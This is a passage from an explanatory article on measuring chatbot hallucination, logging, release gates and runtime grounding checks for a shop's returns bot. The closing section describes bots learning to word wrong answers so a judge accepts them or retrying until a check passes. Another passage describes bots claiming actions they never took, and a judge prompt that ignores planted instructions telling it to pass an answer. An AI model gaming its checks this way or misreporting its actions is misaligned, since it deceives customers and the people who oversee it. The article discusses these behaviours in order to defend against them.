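| Fabricated rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Out-of-date guidance | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Reasons that Randall doesn't list | 36.1% | 21% |

More than half of the failures were omissions, and only about one answer in 29 failed because of a fabricated rule. "Wrong most of the time" therefore exaggerates how often the chatbots stated something false. Still, a customer who isn't told about a tax deadline may lose as much money as one who is told the wrong date.

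The headline rate also depends on the mix of questions. Models failed 88% of the hard questions, which combined several tax rules with exact figures, and 46% of the easiest. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. Claude Opus 5 did best, failing 39% of the time. Saturn has a commercial interest in showing that consumers still need advisers. This is a reason to look closely at its marking scheme, but not evidence that it marked unfairly.

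In December 2025, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% on financial and tax prompts when it could search. This very different result is compatible with Saturn's because OpenAI looked for factual errors, while Saturn failed an answer for a single missing requirement. The questions and models were also different.

The consumer organisation Which? also tested chatbots on money questions and gave them accuracy scores between 58% and 67%. Some errors were inventions, such as a savings product that didn't exist, and others were out of date, such as capital gains tax rates that stopped applying in October 2024. These scores aren't directly comparable with Saturn's average pass rate of 43%, because an accuracy score can include credit for partly correct answers, which Saturn's rule doesn't allow.

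### Which rates can be compared

Two rates are comparable only if their publishers would give the same answers to all six questions. In practice, this usually limits a comparison to models in one test. The hospital study is the closest in kind to a grounding rate for the returns bot, because the tool worked from supplied records, but a summary with 60 factual units is a much harder task than a three-sentence reply about returns. The last column below shows which comparisons are fair:

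| Published rate | Unit | Denominator | Evidence | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking, August 2025: 4.5% | Incorrect claim | All claims in answers to typical ChatGPT prompts | Open web | o3, gpt-5-main and GPT-4o in the same test |
| gpt-5-thinking, August 2025: 4.8% | Answer with a major error | All answers to those prompts | Open web | The same three models |
| gpt-5-thinking, December 2025: 1.1% | Incorrect claim | All claims in the later test | Open web | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in that test, but not the August 4.5% |
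| gpt-5-thinking, SimpleQA: 40% | Wrong answer | All questions, including declined ones | Reference answers | Other models on SimpleQA without search |
| GPT-5.5 Instant: 52.5% reduction | Hallucinated claim | GPT-5.3 Instant's result on high-stakes prompts | Open web | Only GPT-5.3 Instant |
| Mythos Preview, 12 languages: 12.1% | Wrong answer | All questions, including "unsure" | Reference answers | Other models in the same test |
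| Hospital assistant: 11.79% | Flagged factual unit | 40,452 units in 671 summaries | Apparently the patients' records | Another tool on the same records with the same detector |
| Saturn's finance test: 57% | Answer that fails any requirement | All answers from 17 models | Saturn's required points | Models within Saturn's test, but not Which?'s scores |

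## What a production bot's evaluation should track

Published rates can help a shop choose a model, but the shop needs its own records to know how well its returns bot works. It needs to log each answer, test every new version before release and keep checking the bot afterward. It also needs several measures, because a developer can often raise one by letting another fall.

### What to log

To judge an answer fairly, staff need to know what the bot had to work with. For Answer A, the reply that wrongly gave customers 90 days to return an item, the log might contain:

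| What to log | Example | What it helps staff find out |
|---|---|---|
| Question and earlier messages | "How do returns work?" | Whether the reply answered the question |
| Retrieved passages | All three lines of the returns policy | Whether the bot had the right rule |
| Document version | Returns page, edited 2 March | Whether the rule was in force that day |
| Model and instructions | Model version and prompt number 14 | Which update introduced an error |
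| Answer and citations | Answer A, with a link to the returns page | Whether the linked page supports the answer |
| Tool calls and results | None | Whether the bot did what it told the customer |
| Verdicts | Three claims supported, two unsupported, from judge version 6 | Whether the bot or the judge has changed |
| What happened next | Thumbs-up, then a refund dispute in June | Whether the answer misled the customer |

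The log should hold both the bot's draft and the reply the customer received, since an automatic check may have blocked or changed the draft. Without the draft, the shop can't tell whether the bot has improved or the check is just blocking more drafts.

### When each check runs

Before a release, the new version should answer recent customer questions and a fixed set of test questions, including some that the policy doesn't cover. It should answer each test question several times. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 customer service systems that talk to callers, using 213 simulated phone calls and repeating each one five times. The most accurate system met the accuracy standard in 50% of its calls, but its estimated chance of meeting it on all five attempts at the same call averaged 22%.

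Checks that run on every live answer have to be fast and cheap. An ordinary program can confirm that the links open, that the search step retrieved the cited pages and that the reply is in the customer's language. A small model can also check grounding. *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (Abbes, Prato et al., 2025) found that small models trained for this task were about as accurate as GPT-4o and orders of magnitude faster.

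Slower checks can run on a random sample each day. A large model can compare the sampled answers with all of the shop's current rules and look for omissions. Staff can label some of the same answers, and the shop needs those labels to correct the judge's rate.

If the shop uses two judges, staff should read the answers the judges disagree on. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a study of AI agents for business tasks, had automatic judges label 19,390 conversation turns as grounded or ungrounded. The judges disagreed on 500 turns and settled 443 of them by debate. No person overruled the results, so the judges may have agreed on some wrong labels. A shop's staff could instead read 500 difficult cases over a month.

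### What each measure catches

| Measure | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Retrieval success | The search step doesn't fetch the rule that answers the question |
| Claim-level grounding | The bot makes more unsupported statements |
| Answer-level grounding | More customers receive at least one unsupported statement |
| Severe errors | The bot gets a deadline or another costly rule wrong |
| Citation support | The linked page doesn't back up the sentence |
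| Correct abstention | The bot answers a question that the shop's rules don't cover |
| Needless abstention | The bot declines a question that the rules do cover |
| Coverage | The bot leaves out the rule on sale items |
| Task completion | The bot never creates the return label |
| Fluency, as a minimum | Replies break off or come out in the wrong language |
| User feedback | Replies are rude, confusing or beside the point |

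Fluency needs only a minimum standard, since a more elegant style won't help a customer who has the wrong deadline.

### Finding the cause of a fault

A change in one measure rarely identifies the cause, but several together can narrow it down:

| What changes | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Retrieval success falls and needless abstention rises | The search step |
| Retrieval success is steady, but grounding in the fetched text falls | The model or its instructions |
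| Grounding in the fetched text is steady, but refund disputes rise | An out-of-date or unclear document |
| Grounding rises and coverage falls | Instructions that make the bot say too little |
| The judge flags more answers, but staff find no more errors | The judge |

These are places to start looking. A sale, for example, could cause more refund disputes without any fault in the documents.

In EVA-Bench, voice systems that often misheard names and confirmation codes completed fewer tasks, so speech recognition appeared to be a major cause of failure. But two systems with the same speech recogniser and similar accuracy on these details completed 61% and 47% of their tasks. The first used GPT-5.4 to write its replies and the second used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, so the language model probably explains most of that gap.

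Wrong answers can also come from mistakes in the documents themselves. Lassche, Overeem and Rastogi (2024) found this in *Is Our Chatbot Telling Lies?*, a study of a chatbot that used help documents at AFAS, a Dutch business software company. AFAS began using feedback on the bot to decide which documents to improve. A shop could do the same by sending each wrong answer to whoever maintains the page it was based on.

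### Release gates and alerts

A release gate is a standard that a new version must meet before customers can use it. The shop can base its limit for severe errors on what they cost. Suppose each answer saves the shop $4 of staff time, and a severe error, such as a wrong return deadline, costs an average of $40. If 10% of answers had severe errors, they would wipe out the savings. The shop decides that they may use up at most a fifth of the savings, or $0.80 per answer:

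highest acceptable rate = $0.80 ÷ $40 = 2%

Staff then check 500 of the new version's answers. Ten severe errors would be exactly 2%, but a version with a higher true rate could have fewer by luck, so the shop approves a version only if staff find four or fewer. A version with a true rate of 2% has about a 3% chance of passing. However, a good version with a true rate of 1% would fail more than half the time. By checking more answers, the shop could approve more good versions without approving more bad ones.

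If a severe error cost $200, the limit would fall to 0.4%, and staff would have to check 2,500 answers to apply the same rule. It might be cheaper to pass those questions to staff. The cost of an error should include what customers lose. Otherwise, the shop could set a high limit for errors that mostly hurt other people.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a study of customer support agents, describes a similar gate. After a successful test with live customers, people review production conversations, and fewer than 5% of the reviewed segments must contain a critical error. The developers used the hallucination rate on their test set to compare candidates, but they did not apply a single cutoff to every version of the set.

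Each important measure needs its own passing threshold, because an average can hide a serious failure. In EVA-Bench, a call passes on accuracy only if it passes every accuracy measure. It needs a score of at least 0.95 for speaking details such as confirmation codes correctly, but only 0.5 for conciseness. A wrong code can ruin a call, while a long-winded reply is usually just annoying.

Alerts detect problems after release. Suppose the returns bot gives 330 answers a day and its judge normally flags 8% of them, or about 26. An alert set at 42 flags a day would go off by chance only about once a year. If a broken search step made half of the answers bad, a judge that catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones would flag about 140. The alert would go off that day, and the shop would know about the problem.

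The daily alert is much worse at detecting gradual changes. If the share of bad answers rose from 4% to 8%, the judge would flag about 36 a day, and the alert would have only an 18% chance of going off each day. A weekly alert set at 224 flags would catch the same change about 98% of the time. The shop should use both, and have staff read some of the flagged answers before anyone changes the bot.

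### Checking answers before customers see them

A runtime check evaluates each reply before or just as the customer receives it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each offer one and document what it needs and returns in Amazon's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* and Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*. Microsoft's overview, *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, gives the limits for its service and still describes the check as a preview.

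| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | Up to 100,000 characters | Up to 200 passages of 10,000 characters | Up to 55,000 characters |
| Result | Separate scores for grounding and relevance | A support score and citations for each sentence | Grounded or ungrounded |
| Threshold | Set by the developer, from 0 to 0.99 | 0.6 by default for citing a passage | None for the yes-or-no result |
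| After a failure | A preset message replaces the reply, or the check only reports the problem | The developer decides | The developer decides, or the service corrects the text |
| Stated delay | None | Under half a second | None, but a slower mode gives reasons |

If a developer sets the grounding threshold in Amazon's check at 0.7, the check blocks every reply that scores lower. The default version isn't meant for conversations, and it lowers the score for reasonable inferences and chatty phrasing, so the returns bot could lose points for saying "Happy to help!" A newer version handles conversation better but scores replies differently, so AWS advises developers to retest their thresholds before switching.

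Google Cloud's grounding check treats each sentence as one claim and gives no credit for a partly correct sentence. In Google Cloud's example, an answer correctly names the director of *Titanic* but names Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet as its stars. The whole sentence about the stars fails, even though Winslet was in the film, and the answer scores 0.54. A reply with nine supported sentences and one that gives a wrong deadline could still score about 0.9. A shop that uses this service should therefore apply its threshold to each sentence's score, which the service can also provide.

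Microsoft's automatic correction can replace a wrong number with the one in the source. In Microsoft's example, it changes an interest rate from 5% to 4.5%. But if the source is an old page, the service could replace a correct deadline with an outdated one. Microsoft's check also supports only English and needs a question of at least three words, so a customer's one-word question, such as "Returns?", would be too short.

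Blocking a reply is harder if the bot displays it word by word. AWS warns that a customer may receive all of an irrelevant reply before the check flags it. To be sure of stopping a bad reply, the shop has to hold it back until the check has finished, so the customer waits for both the whole reply and the check. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes a check built into its model service that can either block an ungrounded reply or let it through and report which words were ungrounded.

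The guides don't give error rates, so the shop has to measure how many good answers each check blocks. Suppose the bot gives 10,000 answers, 4% of them bad, and a check catches 80% of the bad answers but wrongly blocks 5% of the good ones. It stops 320 bad answers and 480 good ones. If staff handle all 800 at $4 each, the check costs $3,200. It prevents $12,800 in losses if a bad answer costs $40, but only $2,560 if it costs $8. The check saves money only if a bad answer costs more than $10, so the shop might use it for answers about deadlines but not about opening hours.

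The shop can start by letting the check report problems without blocking anything, then compare its scores with staff labels. The shop should choose the threshold on one set of answers and test it on another, as with a judge's prompt. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) chose a threshold on 15,090 responses and applied it unchanged to 2,700 others.

### How a check performed at AFAS

AFAS support staff were already using a chatbot to help answer questions, and the company wanted to know which replies could go straight to customers. Lassche and colleagues considered language model judges slow, expensive and inconsistent, so they instead studied why staff rejected answers and turned those reasons into rules for checking replies.

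One rule checks whether the buttons and menu items in an answer exist in the help documents. An answer that names one missing from the documents scores 1 out of 5, and an answer that copies a set of instructions almost word for word scores 5. Other answers get a score based on several weaker signs, such as whether their verbs and subjects appear together in the documents. The check covers only yes-or-no questions and requests for instructions.

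The check caught 55% of the answers that staff had rated completely untrue. Holding back every answer that scored below 3 would catch 64% of them, but it would also stop 21% of the answers rated completely true. And 18% of the completely untrue answers got the top score. Lassche and colleagues estimate that identifying good answers automatically could save 15,000 hours of work a year, but sending every top-scoring answer without staff reading it first would also give customers those untrue answers.

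These percentages are very uncertain. The test set had only 32 completely untrue answers, and the check didn't score all of them. The published percentages are consistent with either 11 or 22 scored answers. If 22 were scored, the 95% confidence interval for the 55% figure is about 35% to 73%. Staff also chose which answers to rate, so the sample wasn't random.

A modern judge would probably catch more than simple rules would, but the rules can still be useful alongside it. The returns bot could check that every number of days in its reply also appears in the policy. This would catch "90 days" and "five working days" in Answer A. It would miss "refunds arrive within 30 days", because the policy contains that number for a different purpose.

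### Conversations and actions

In a longer conversation, one error can lead to others. Suppose the returns bot wrongly tells a customer that the limit is 90 days. The customer then asks about a kettle bought two months ago, and the bot replies that there is still time to return it. If the judge treats the bot's first answer as evidence, the second will look supported.

*TEA-Bench* (2026), a test of emotional support chatbots that use tools, avoids this problem. After each turn, its judge reads the whole conversation but checks only the latest reply. It compares each fact in that reply with what the user has said and what the tools have returned. For a shop's chatbot, the customer's messages are good evidence of when they bought the kettle but not of the shop's rules, because a customer who writes "your site says 90 days" may be mistaken.

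A bot with tools can also make false claims about its own actions. If the returns bot writes "I've sent your refund" without having called the refund tool, checking the reply against policy pages won't reveal the error, so the judge needs the record of tool calls. *SALMONN-duo* (2026), a study of voice agents, includes a customer support judge prompt that tells the judge not to assume an action happened unless the record contains it. The prompt also tells the judge to ignore any instructions in the conversation, because a customer or a web page could include text telling it to pass the answer.

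EVA-Bench tests both what a bot does and what it says. Simulated callers contact an airline, a healthcare employer's HR department or an IT help desk. A program measures task completion by comparing the database at the end of the call with the expected result. Claude Opus 4.6 separately rates faithfulness by checking for five kinds of problem: invented tool inputs, misreported tool results, policy violations, failure to clear up an ambiguous request, and other invented information. It rates each from 1 (a serious problem) to 3 (no problem), and the call's faithfulness score is the lowest of the five.

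Across the 12 systems, 43.5% of calls scored 1, 32.0% scored 2 and 24.4% scored 3. Bogavelli and colleagues count a 2 as a pass, so 56.4% of calls passed on faithfulness, but only 24.4% had no faithfulness problems. They argue that requiring a 3 would be unrealistic for current voice systems. A company should base its own standard on the consequences of errors, since a minor problem in an airline call might be serious in a call about medicine.

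The 43.5% isn't a hallucination rate, because a call could get a 1 for a skipped confirmation that was required, even if everything the system told the caller was true. One serious problem was enough to fail a whole call, and the researchers chose situations that are hard for voice systems. Their judge's ratings agreed well with two linguists' ratings, slightly better than the linguists agreed with each other. But the linguists had seen the verdicts of three candidate judges before giving their own, which may have increased agreement.

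### Whether outcomes matter more

A shop runs a returns bot to help customers return goods without trouble, so someone could reasonably argue that it should measure whether they do, rather than the bot's grounding rate. An agent can lower its hallucination rate by answering less, so *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* also measures how often the agent addresses what the customer needs. Kabra and colleagues, who built Bloomberg's assistant, call user satisfaction "the ultimate measure" of success.

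Outcomes should decide whether the bot is worth having, but a bot can complete a task and still make false statements. In EVA-Bench, the GPT-Realtime-1.5 system completed 74% of its tasks but passed every accuracy measure in only 47% of calls. In more than a third of the tasks it completed (27% of calls), it left the database exactly right but failed another accuracy measure, usually faithfulness. A returns bot could similarly create the right return label but give the customer the wrong deadline for posting the parcel.

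Outcomes also take time to appear and have many causes. A shop that waited for refund disputes to rise would learn of a wrong deadline only after it had cost customers money. Kabra and colleagues followed more than 200 employees for five months after introducing their new system. Approval, measured by thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, was 28% higher in relative terms than for the previous version, but they warn that changes in search quality, design and users could also have affected the result.

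The shop's main target could be the share of questions the bot resolves correctly without the customer having to come back, with a strict limit on severe errors. The grounding rate would then help staff find out why the bot missed the target or exceeded the limit. A hallucination rate works poorly as the only target, but without it the shop would lose its earliest warning of many costly mistakes.

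### When a bot learns to please its judge

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing. Training a bot on a judge's verdicts carries the same risk. The bot may learn to make fewer unsupported claims, or it may learn to word them so that the judge accepts them.

This can happen without any training. A developer who tries 20 sets of instructions and keeps the highest-scoring one is also selecting answers that suit the judge, and so is a bot that rewrites its reply until it passes the runtime check. Suppose the bot keeps giving a wrong deadline and the check has an 80% chance of catching it each time. The error gets through 20% of the time with one attempt and 49% of the time with up to three, if the verdicts are independent. The shop should limit the number of attempts and then pass the question to staff.

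Using a second judge model for the final test can help show whether an improvement is real. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* reports hallucination rates for its finished agents under several judge models. If an improvement appears only under the judge that developers used for training, it probably isn't real. An improvement that appears under all the judges is more convincing, though they may all miss the same errors.

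Staff labels are the best safeguard. Suppose the judge flags 8% of answers before a round of changes and 5% afterwards, but staff find that 4% of answers are bad both times. The judge may be missing more errors or raising fewer false alarms, but customers are no better off. The shop should also keep some test questions that the developers never see.
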